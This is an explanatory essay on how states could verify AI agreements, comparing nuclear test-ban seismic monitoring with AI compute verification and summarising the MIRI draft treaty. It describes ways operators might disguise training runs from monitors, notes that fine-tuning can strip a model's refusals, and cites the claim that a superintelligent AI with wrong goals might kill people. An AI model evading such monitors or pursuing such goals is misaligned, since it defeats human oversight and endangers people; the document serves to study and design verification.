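Seismic estimates had meanwhile complicated another agreement. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but they did not ratify it because they disagreed about verification. By the formulas above, a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of about 6.08. Anyone who applied the Nevada formula to that magnitude would get about 470 kilotons and suspect a gross violation.

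By then, American analysts knew they had to correct for geology but disagreed about how much. In 1984 the Reagan administration accused the Soviets of likely breaches. Four years later the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found the seismic evidence consistent with Soviet compliance.

The administration wanted to measure explosions on site with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole near the bomb. When the bomb goes off, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments on the surface record how quickly it gets shorter. A larger explosion sends out a faster shock wave, so technicians can work out the yield from the speed without looking inside the bomb.

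At the Washington summit in December 1987, the two governments agreed to try out their methods together. In the Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet teams measured an explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and another at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. On the day of the second test, which was early for a scientific verdict, the White House declared that the experiments had shown its preferred method to be effective and nonintrusive (Reagan Library 1988). The tests also gave seismologists explosions of known size with which to correct their formulas. A new protocol let each side measure the other's larger tests on site, and both countries ratified the treaty in 1990.

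*Joint Verification Experiment*, by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reports that Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team in Nevada, thought the personal contact between the weapons scientists mattered more than the procedures. It also says the experiment grew out of the thaw that followed Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985. The scientists' work helped the two governments finish an agreement both already wanted, but there is little reason to think it would have changed their minds a few years earlier.

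### The 1996 treaty and its network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in September 1996, less than three years after negotiations began. A preparatory organisation in Vienna is building the treaty's monitoring system of 337 facilities, most of which already operate. Seismic stations monitor for underground tests, underwater microphones cover the oceans, and other stations detect low-frequency sound or radioactive particles and gases. The data go to all member states, including those that could not afford their own network.

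North Korea's six nuclear explosions have tested the monitoring system. The table gives the magnitude that the organisation reported for each explosion, and the yield it would imply under the Nevada and Semipalatinsk formulas.

| North Korean test | Magnitude | Yield by the Nevada formula, kilotons | Yield by the Semipalatinsk formula, kilotons |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 4.1 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
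| May 2009 | 4.5 | 5 | 1 |
| February 2013 | 4.9 | 16 | 4 |
| January 2016 | 4.8 | 12 | 3 |
| September 2016 | 5.1 | 29 | 7 |
| September 2017 | 6.1 | 490 | 160 |

Neither formula fits North Korea exactly, and most published estimates lie between the two. The network detected every test within hours, even the small one in 2006, when the network was only partly built. About two weeks after that explosion, a station in northern Canada picked up radioactive xenon that analysts traced to North Korea. Such gas can show that an explosion was nuclear, which seismic waves alone cannot. After the 2013 test, the network first detected the gas 55 days later, in Japan, and most of the other tests left no conclusive trace of it.

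Good detection did not stop North Korea from testing again. The network also has trouble detecting very small explosions. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably conducting very low-yield tests, and the monitoring data could neither confirm this nor rule it out.

On-site inspections could help in such cases, but the organisation can carry them out only once the treaty is in force, which requires ratification by 44 named countries. Nine of those ratifications were missing after Russia withdrew its own in 2023. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed by then. Even with the treaty in force, an inspection would need the votes of 30 of the 51 members of the organisation's executive council.

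### What made the research possible

The seismologists only had to determine whether an event was an explosion, where it happened, and how large it was. They did not have to agree on whether nuclear weapons were dangerous or who was to blame for the arms race. An equivalent question for AI would be whether a data centre had used more than an agreed amount of compute for training. Whether a model is safe would be a much worse question to start with, since even friendly institutes got different scores from the same model.

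Using the same instruments also helped. *Seismograph diplomacy* describes how the lack of standard seismographs hampered the early talks, because records from different stations were hard to compare. In 1959 the Soviets refused to consider the new American data, saying the instruments were not the ones the Geneva experts had specified. Joint AI research could avoid such arguments if both countries tested the same monitoring device on the same chips and could each take the device apart beforehand.

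Seismic waves reveal almost nothing about how a bomb works, and other countries can record them without permission. AI is harder to monitor because records of chip use would have to come from inside the data centre. Daley warns that even summary records could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. Researchers could reduce this problem at first by using a purpose-built cluster with no secrets on it, just as the seismologists used earthquakes, but this would not show how much sensitive information a real data centre's records would reveal.

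The Americans wanted to set off small nuclear explosions to improve seismic detection, and the Soviets feared that these would double as weapons tests. The Soviets were partly right, because the Pentagon planned to study weapons effects at the same time. An AI project that needed to train powerful models to test its monitoring could raise the same concern.

Finally, governments funded the work for decades. The $18 million a year that the American panel recommended in 1959 would be about $200 million today. By comparison, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one kind of monitoring hardware, and a further $2 million to $10 million expected for related work. Part of this money came from private donors, who can help start a field but cannot give researchers access to a government's data centres. The paper also found that most specific problems in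 AI verification had received little or no attention by early 2025.

### Should an AI body begin with tools?

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how the two countries could do research that both would trust. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" want tools to be developed before limits are set, and the history of the test ban gives some support for that order. Governments were willing to negotiate for only a few years after the Cold War, and in 1999 the US Senate voted against ratifying the treaty. If the seismologists had started from nothing in 1994, the negotiators might well have run out of time.

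Baker (2023) argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's medium-range missiles before they allowed inspections of the more important long-range ones. Baker found no known major failures of the strongest systems, although they had faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating. For AI, he recommends developing ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and setting up an incomplete system early, with powers that states can quickly extend.

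Verifying AI agreements may also require less new technology than the nuclear history suggests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that checking compliance with rules on AI in data centres could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Amodo, which builds verification hardware and so has an interest in more funding, cites Project Vela and the 1988 experiment as models in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

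The nuclear timetable is too slow for AI, however. Twenty years passed between the first meeting of the Group of Scientific Experts and a treaty. Daley therefore proposes short rounds of testing, which could begin as separate national or unofficial exercises. Unofficial exercises have a precedent. In 1986 an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismic stations near Semipalatinsk, two years before the official teams arrived. American and Chinese researchers, who already cooperate on AI, could do something similar. Bucknall and colleagues note that China has been the Americans' most frequent foreign research partner since 2017, though most work on AI safety comes from Americans without foreign co-authors.

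The more serious worry is that governments will fund research instead of accepting limits. A state can always say the tools are not ready, and in the test-ban talks this was often partly true. Opponents of a ban described the most successful form of cheating they could imagine and treated any remaining risk as a reason to refuse. Daley expects the same with AI, and thinks better tools could make it worse. If a government fears spying, it will hand over less data. The other side then grows more doubtful and asks for more access, which increases the fear.

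The American military supported the partial treaty of 1963 only on condition that a large underground testing programme continued, and it would probably have resisted a full ban even with perfect seismographs. Research was therefore not the main reason that testing continued, but the unsolved technical questions made the military's position easier to defend. An AI body that did only research could provide the same excuse.

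One possible way to reduce this risk, based on the American proposal of 1960, is to ban what current methods can detect and lower the threshold as they improve. An AI agreement could at first cover only very large training runs in declared data centres. The parties would agree in advance what size of hidden run the tools must be able to detect, how quickly and with what probability. If the tools met that standard in joint tests, a lower limit would take effect unless the parties voted to stop it. A government could still refuse the lower limit, but it could no longer cite inadequate detection tools as the reason.

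Like the magnitude 4.75 threshold, a single compute limit would not restrict everyone equally, because it would favour developers with better training methods. Seismologists could correct for the difference between Nevada and Semipalatinsk once they had explosions of known size at both sites, but a similar correction for compute would be harder because AI companies keep their training methods secret.

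## How commitments on AI could be checked

On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, which brings Western and Chinese AI experts together, published a paper by American, Chinese and European authors on how states could check one another's commitments on AI. Shih and colleagues examine how to turn a goal into a concrete claim that outsiders can check. They discuss three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

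Broadly, the evidence can come from people, proofs or infrastructure. The people are inspectors, evaluators and whistleblowers, who provide oversight. A proof is a record or calculation that a checker can test without trusting whoever supplied it. The infrastructure consists of chips, buildings and power supplies. Shih and colleagues add that some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing and contact with authorities and companies.

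### From a goal to four claims

A commitment to do no training run above a stated compute limit without prior testing is better than a commitment not to train dangerous models without testing. Inspectors can count compute, but they cannot check the second commitment because two states may disagree about which models are dangerous. The states still have to define "prior", since nobody can test a model before it exists. One workable rule is that a run must stop when it reaches the limit and may continue only after evaluators have tested the model as it then stands. Because developers train models in several stages, the states also have to decide whether later training of the same model counts towards its compute total.

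With those definitions, a state complies if four claims are true:

1. It has declared all its advanced chips and their locations.
2. The chips do only the work that their owners declare.
3. Each declared training run used the compute that the developer reported.
4. Evaluators tested the model from that run before it went past the limit.

All four have to hold, because a perfect record of one training run means little if the state has another, secret data centre.

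Scientists who advise the UN reached a similar view of what can be checked. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, a summary of their 2025 brief, outsiders could soon verify how much compute a developer uses and for what, where it trains its models, where the training data came from, and whether it follows its safety procedures. They could not reliably verify a model's capabilities by examining its inner workings, because the methods are too immature. The fourth claim is therefore only that a test took place, not that the model is safe.

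### Ten methods and a scale of maturity

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect forbidden training runs and data centres, grouped by what the inspected state, or the chip industry, has to agree to.

| What the method requires | Methods | Claims it mainly helps to check |
|---|---|---|
| No consent | Satellite and heat images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence | 1, and partly 2 |
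| Access to sites | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers | 1 to 4 |
| Rules on chip design | Location tracking, automatic reports of forbidden use | 1 and 2 |

The last column is an interpretation, since Wasil and colleagues did not sort their methods by these four claims.

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates 20 hardware-based mechanisms on a four-point scale: deployable now, near-term (needing engineering but no basic research), in need of research and development (plausible, but without a working prototype), or speculative. Ansari found that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. They include meters built into chips, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and hardware that enforces a limit by itself.

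### Which chips exist and where they are

Most verification plans, including the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), start with a register of chips. The register is easiest to keep if it begins at the factory, where inspectors could count the chips and then track them by serial number to the data centres.

Plan A is a proposal for a US-China agreement that circulated in July 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories, buyers and data centres would have to register with their government and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips.

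Critics called this "Orwellian". The blog replies that the United States already regulates medicines such as Xanax much like this, from factory to pharmacy, and that a month's supply still costs about $14. The comparison is fair for the register, which would affect a limited number of large companies. It is less convincing for another part of Plan A, which would eventually let either government halt the chips in the registered data centres at any time, a power no drug regulator gives a foreign rival.

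A new register would have gaps, because companies already own many chips and smugglers have moved some of them. Gomes cites a network that American prosecutors broke up in 2025, which had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in about seven months. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about a month on 10,000 H100s, by the estimate in the section on nuclear inspection, so it would take about two months on 5,000.

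The Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that enforces export controls, would have trouble filling these gaps alone. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a think tank report, describes the agency as having a small budget and outdated technology in July 2026. Even the $450 million that the Trump administration requested for the next fiscal year would not fully solve the problem. IAPS therefore considers it most practical for private companies to do part of the checking alongside the agency. This may satisfy the US government, but China would be very unlikely to trust an American chipmaker's reports about American chips.

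Chips could also help confirm their location. A server at a known place sends a chip a message, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 km away. This can often establish the country but not the building. The method also depends on the key staying inside the chip. Wasil and colleagues caution that nobody has yet determined how well some hardware methods of this kind work in practice.

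Inspectors can check a data centre's declared chips on site without looking at every one. Suppose a data centre declares 100,000 chips and 1% of them are missing or not what the owner says. If inspectors pick 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see the chips, the chance that all 300 are in order is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so they would find the problem about 95% of the time. In general, a sample of *k* items finds at least one fault with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*, where *f* is the share of faulty items.

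Inspectors can sample only the sites they know about. States can look for others using satellite images, thermal images and records of large electricity use, imports or payments. The nuclear agency already uses satellite images to check declarations and plan inspections. Large data centres give off a lot of heat that is hard to mask, but Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that these methods work much less well for smaller sites.

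### What the chips are doing

Even a complete register does not show whether a chip is training a model or answering customers' questions (inference). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors could narrow the task by excluding data centres whose chips are too few or too weak for a large training run. Inspectors could also order the remaining chips switched off, but that would be very expensive because the chips may be running valuable or critical services, so inspectors need a way to let permitted work continue.

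Electricity meters are the most readily available instrument, and Ansari rates them as deployable for coarse detection. An H100, including its share of the servers and cooling, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so a site with 100,000 of them would use about 140 megawatts. If inspectors misjudged the site's consumption by 10%, they could overlook the work of 10,000 chips, enough to perform 10^25 FLOP in a month. Inspectors can also learn little from the total about the kind of work being done, since a climate simulation can use as much power as AI training.

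Software that classifies workloads is more specific. It combines several signals, such as power, network traffic, and processor and memory use. Ansari reports that such classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. He considers them deployable where the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who wants to mislead them.

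A classifier with 95% accuracy can also produce mostly false alarms when few jobs are training runs. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training runs, and the classifier mislabels 5% of each kind. It would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so more than four out of five alarms would be false. Inspectors would need a second, more careful check for every flagged job.

### A prototype that measures electric current

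In April, Ansari noted that no published study gave the false alarm rate for detecting training from power use. A prototype from November now provides one, but for chips rather than a whole data centre. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current flowing into a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work. He used a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire that fits around a cable and senses the current without touching the circuit or accessing the chip's software.

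Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, training a model or running one. He then fitted a statistical model only to the recordings of permitted work, which were those of idling and inference. The monitor raises an alarm when the current no longer resembles permitted work, so inspectors do not have to know in advance what a forbidden run looks like. Kimpson also tried five ways an operator might disguise training.

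The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of recording that contained training, disguised or not. In continuous use it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically after three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

These are strong results from a small test. With no misses in 188 episodes, the true miss rate could be as high as about 1.6%, and a single false alarm gives only a very rough idea of how often they occur. If every chip in a 10,000-chip data centre had such a monitor, and each monitor gave a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour.

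They could cope with this by looking for many alarms at once. A hidden run on 800 chips should set off nearly all 800 monitors within seconds, which would stand out against 19 scattered false alarms a minute. This works only if the false alarms are independent. A software update that changed how every chip draws power could set off every monitor in the building.

The monitor also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of idle time, so the mistake was obvious. But if the recording contains training, the monitor may treat later training as normal and raise no alarm. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording, and probably repeat it whenever the data centre introduced a new kind of work.

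### Meters inside the chip

Hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into or attached to a chip to report or limit its use, could measure compute directly. Ansari compares three designs:

- Thousands of tiny security blocks spread across the chip, each of which allows only a licensed amount of work. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. They back one another up, but no single protective casing encloses them.
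- A separate processor in a sealed enclosure, which monitors everything that goes into and out of the AI chip. It is easier to protect, but if it fails the whole system fails, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.
- The performance counters that an H100 already has. They are the cheapest option and the weakest, because their designers intended them for finding faults and did not protect them against the chip's owner.

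Ansari suggests using the existing counters for domestic rules, where the companies cooperate, and sealed processors where the stakes are higher. He argues that the designs don't have to be unbreakable as long as tampering leaves visible traces, as it does on the seals that nuclear inspectors use. A broken seal doesn't prove that a state cheated, but it gives inspectors a reason to inspect again.

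### Whether the declared run is the real one

Suppose a developer declares a training run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below a limit of 10^25. Inspectors can check this against the developer's training records. During a long run, developers regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints. The developer could compute a fingerprint of each checkpoint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and give it to the inspectors immediately. Inspectors would learn nothing useful about the model from the fingerprint, but it would keep the developer from secretly changing the checkpoint later.

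After the run, the inspectors choose random stretches between checkpoints. For each one, they load the first checkpoint, repeat the training with the recorded data and see whether they arrive at the second. If the developer divided the run into 1,000 stretches and falsified 5% of them, a sample of 60 would reveal at least one false stretch about 95% of the time. The inspectors would have to repeat only 6% of the run. For a run that used 10,000 chips for a month, that means using 600 chips for another month.

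The results rarely match exactly, because AI chips round numbers as they calculate and small differences in the order of the calculations slightly change the result. Inspectors therefore have to decide how large a difference to accept, and a larger tolerance leaves more room for false records. A full cryptographic proof of training would remove the need to repeat any calculations, but Ansari counts it among the least mature mechanisms.

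Training records can confirm that a declared run happened, but they cannot rule out an undeclared one. To do that, inspectors have to account for the chips' time, much as nuclear inspectors account for plutonium. If a data centre has 100,000 chips and its records explain 95% of their working time, the remaining 5% equals the working time of 5,000 chips, which could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in two months. Small gaps in the records of very large data centres therefore matter, and will matter more as the data centres grow.

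### Whether the evaluators tested that model

An evaluator who tests a model over the internet sees only its answers. The developer could connect a different model, by mistake or on purpose, and the answers would still look reasonable. FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic and academic partners released in November 2026, addresses this problem. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. It can then supply a cryptographic proof that a particular answer came from the model with that fingerprint, without revealing the weights.

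Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives figures for Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights. Preparing the fingerprint takes about 39 minutes and is done once per model. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. Making the proof takes the AI chips roughly 72 to 94 times as much work as producing the answer normally.

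This is practical for a safety test. At the reported speed of 110 tokens a second, one H100 could produce proofs for 1,000 test questions of this length in less than three hours, and the evaluator could check them in less than five. A company could not prove every answer it sells, but it could prove a random sample, as long as it could not tell beforehand which answers the evaluators would pick. Proving one answer in a thousand would add roughly 7 to 9% to the work of its chips.

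Help Net Security also reports that the developers used a proof assistant, software that checks mathematical arguments, to establish that their protocol is sound, but they do not promise that the fast program people would run matches it exactly. Ticong writes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that FlashProve uses whole-number arithmetic, but AI services normally use rounded decimals. When the researchers compared 192 ordinary answers with the whole-number version, none matched its first choice at every position. A looser comparison is possible but proves less. Anthropic has announced no plan to build FlashProve into its services and does not maintain the code.

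To check the fourth claim, inspectors would compare the fingerprint of the model that the evaluators tested with the fingerprint of the checkpoint at which the training run reached the limit. The two must match, and the test must be dated before the rest of the run. These checks would not show that the test was any good. The evaluators might have asked easy questions or failed to get the model's best performance, as the first joint test by the AI safety institutes showed.

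### Evaluators, interviews and whistleblowers

Employees can notice things that monitoring equipment does not record, such as a project that everybody avoids mentioning. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection alongside software and hardware methods, because employees can confirm or contradict their employer's claims. It also says that companies' self-reports do not replace outside checks.

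Embedded evaluators are the most direct outside check. After Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit them, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported in October that nobody had settled who would pay them, how much they would see or whom they would report to. Most work for small non-profits, such as METR and Apollo Research. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI had announced by early December that it was allowing at least some form of embedded evaluators.

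In the same period, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they thought they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed that account. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but an agreement could prevent much of this uncertainty by stating in advance what employees may tell an evaluator.

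*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors look at the whole organisation, including models used only internally, information security and how the company makes safety decisions. It proposes standard "AI Assurance Levels" to make clear what an audit can and cannot establish. The first level would be the baseline for all frontier AI, and the second a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. States would need such a scale to compare each other's audits, because "audited" could otherwise mean anything from a review of documents to months of access.

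Each country also starts from different laws. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that California's SB 53 leaves companies to design their safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. In China, regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind AI services offered to the public. But Poe Zhao, an analyst interviewed in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, points out that the rules don't give independent evaluators an ongoing role inside developers. China's latest safety framework asks developers to validate safety during training, but it is only guidance. The binding rules might not cover a model that a Chinese company never offered to the public.

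Whistleblowers can report violations without the inspected state's consent, at least in principle. Wasil and colleagues cite the US financial regulator's programme as a model. It pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money received $83 million from a $415 million settlement. Governments could offer similar rewards, legal help and secure channels to people who report forbidden AI work.

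The precedent is weaker between rival states, because the Merrill Lynch informants had American courts to protect them, while an engineer who reports a secret government project to a foreign inspectorate may be charged with espionage. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews, so that employees do not have to approach inspectors themselves. If inspectors interview everyone in a group, the authorities also cannot easily tell who disclosed information.

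The methods can be combined, so none has to be reliable by itself. If three independent methods each had a 30% chance of detecting a secret run, at least one would detect it 66% of the time, well above the 32% that deterred cheating in Gan's example. But the methods are not fully independent, because a smaller project produces less heat, buys fewer chips and has fewer employees who might talk. The actual chance of detection, which nobody has measured, would therefore be lower than 66%.

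### Checking a claim without seeing the secrets

An inspector who repeats part of a training run needs the checkpoint, the data and the code. Anyone who copied these could continue the training elsewhere, so companies and their governments will refuse such access if they can. Giving an inspector more access makes the finding more reliable but also increases the damage a leak would do.

One way out is to restrict what leaves the building. A Lawfare article describes the principle: one side runs an agreed program on its private data and shows the other only the result, along with assurance that it used the right program and the right data. For a training record, a check could go like this:

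1. The developer has already given the inspectors the fingerprints of its checkpoints.
2. The inspectors choose a stretch of the run at random.
3. The developer loads the files into a computer that stands in its own country and that both sides have examined.
4. The computer confirms that the files have the right fingerprints, repeats the stretch and reports only whether the results match and how much compute it used.
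5. Both sides watch as the developer erases or destroys the memory.

The inspectors learn whether the record is true. The weights never leave the developer's country, and no inspector has read them.

This idea has support on both sides. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University in Beijing writes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong also calls for tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Amodo makes a similar case for checking narrow claims. FlashProve shows that such a proof is possible for a model's answers, but no one has shown it for a frontier training run.

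Rivals also have to trust the equipment. According to CADE, the UN advisers' options include jointly operated data centres and confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data encrypted even from the computer's operator. The advisers also want several countries to audit such hardware for hidden weaknesses and surveillance functions. Chinese officials would have reason to worry about a security function designed by an American company, and vice versa. A simple sensor, such as a coil of wire, is easier to trust because both sides can take it apart.

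Many data centres will be full of existing chips for years, so equipment that can be added to those chips would help with verification. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya, proposes such a system for an agreement between rival states. The paper is a working draft, and Cankaya invites engineers and diplomats to point out its flaws.

Checks would still expose some secrets, since even summary records and lists of data centres reveal something about a country's AI programme. Governments would have to accept this disclosure or settle for a weaker agreement.

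### What is hard to check at all

The example works reasonably well because large training runs need many chips. Other commitments offer inspectors much less to look at.

| Commitment | Why it is hard to check | What inspectors could check instead |
|---|---|---|
| Not to work on certain research ideas | An idea needs no special building or equipment | Large experiments, and what staff say in interviews |
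| Not to train small but dangerous models | Too many ordinary computers could do it | Sites and chip purchases above a certain size |
| Not to misuse models that anyone can download | Copies run on private computers | Tests before the developer releases the model |
| To build only safe models | States have no agreed measure of safety | Whether evaluators carried out specified tests |

Research ideas are the hardest to check. A researcher may need only some thought and a few small experiments, well within a compute limit, to discover how to train a model with much less compute. Inspectors could look for large experiments that test such ideas, but they would also see the research that companies most want to protect.

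Small-scale work is hard to check because inspectors can visit dozens of large data centres but not every university and office with a few AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that the size of a site is becoming a less reliable sign of the scale of work done there, because developers are getting better at training one model on chips in several places. A lower size threshold for inspections would help, but it would also cover many innocent owners.

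Most of these methods don't work on models that are already public. Gomes notes that the site Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that people can run smaller versions on consumer hardware. Changing a model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests takes far less compute than any threshold in use. Gomes therefore wants to place safeguards in the chips that run the models. That might work for future chips but not for the computers people already own, so the last good opportunity to check a downloadable model is before its release.

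### What an agreement could use today

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative concluded that, even under pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics, states could verify many agreements without speculative advances. They could check some of these agreements with existing hardware, while others would need large investments in new equipment. This is compatible with Ansari's less hopeful findings, because Ansari looked only at hardware mechanisms, and inspectors can make up for some missing technology with more access.

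In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), David (in Somerville), who says he is not an expert, writes that a pause agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. He sees better tools mainly as a way to turn the data centres back on. This seems right, because inspectors can use 1980s methods to confirm that a data centre is shut down, but they need new ones to confirm that 100,000 busy chips are only answering questions.

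The field that would develop these tools is small but growing. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that over 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them. Topics included repeated computation, physical sensors and cryptographic proofs.

In August, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommended that countries with national AI institutes work together to build the technical capacity for verification. The institutes could begin with a joint test of a monitor like Kimpson's. Several would run the same declared work on the same type of chip while another team added training at unannounced times. They would then compare how many of these episodes they caught and how many false alarms they got. The results would give negotiators error rates from more than one laboratory.

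## A treaty with limits and inspectors: the MIRI draft

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, have drafted a treaty that would use most of these checks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out 15 articles with a commentary on each. The treaty would stop the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing models. It is probably the most detailed draft yet of an AI treaty based on verification.

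### The premise and who disputes it

The treaty aims to prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Scher and colleagues start from a claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, that ASI built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. Training shapes a model's behaviour by automatically adjusting billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably use those numbers to give the model a chosen goal. A capable enough system with the wrong goals might kill people deliberately to stop them from building a competitor, or kill them as a side effect of pursuing something else.

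Many AI researchers disagree. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, dismisses the fear of extinction and thinks language models cannot lead to human-level intelligence. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology, like electricity, and that its effects will spread over decades. Others accept the danger but consider it far from certain. Amodei has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

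Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of extinction, far below the near-certainty claimed in the book, would be enough to justify the treaty. Their reason is that governments already take strict precautions against nuclear accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. This argument holds only if the treaty would lower the risk, and someone who puts the risk at one in ten thousand could reasonably conclude that the treaty's drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

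The idea has some public support. In a conference version of the paper, Scher and colleagues cite a statement from late 2025 in which tens of thousands of people called for a ban on superintelligence. The ban would last until the public strongly supported building it and scientists broadly agreed that this could be done safely.

### Two governments in charge

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries paused, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The treaty therefore puts the two countries in charge of a coalition that other states would join.

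The two governments would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could add others later. The Council would set policy, appoint the head of the coalition's agency and decide by consensus, so each Council member would have a veto. It could also amend the treaty for every country that joined, even while the two governments were its only members. Treaty members outside the Council could only make recommendations.

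The new agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would have seven divisions: chip tracking and manufacturing, chip use, research controls, information from member states, technical reviews, administration and finance, and legal compliance.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but it is hard to include in the treaty because China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying a nuclear arrangement. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

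### The limits on training

The treaty sorts training runs by the compute they use.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs a report beforehand, approved methods, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

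The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, the same level at which Trager and colleagues suggested requiring a licence. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the treaty would have prohibited training it. By mid-2025 there were 50 to 100 models above the limit, many of which anyone can download. Copies that have been downloaded cannot be recalled, so the treaty has a separate limit on further training.

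For a run in the middle band, the developer must give the agency supervised access to all the code and data. Either country's inspectors can refuse approval, and the agency can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. The agency can also make exceptions, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars, even above 10^24 FLOP.

### How long would 16 chips need?

Any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, are connected at more than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on a task.

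Members would have 120 days to find these chips, move them if necessary and register them. After that they would have to update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving a chip. Even a broken chip would count until the agency certified its destruction. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. If the agency could not verify what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

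Someone might keep exactly 16 H100s, which nobody monitors, and use them for a forbidden training run. The time this takes is the limit divided by the number of chips, the operations each can do per second, and the share of that capacity in use. The treaty rates an H100 at 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second in a number format called FP16. If the chips run at 50% of capacity, the calculation is:

10^24 / (16 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.5) ≈ 1.26 × 10^8 seconds, or about four years

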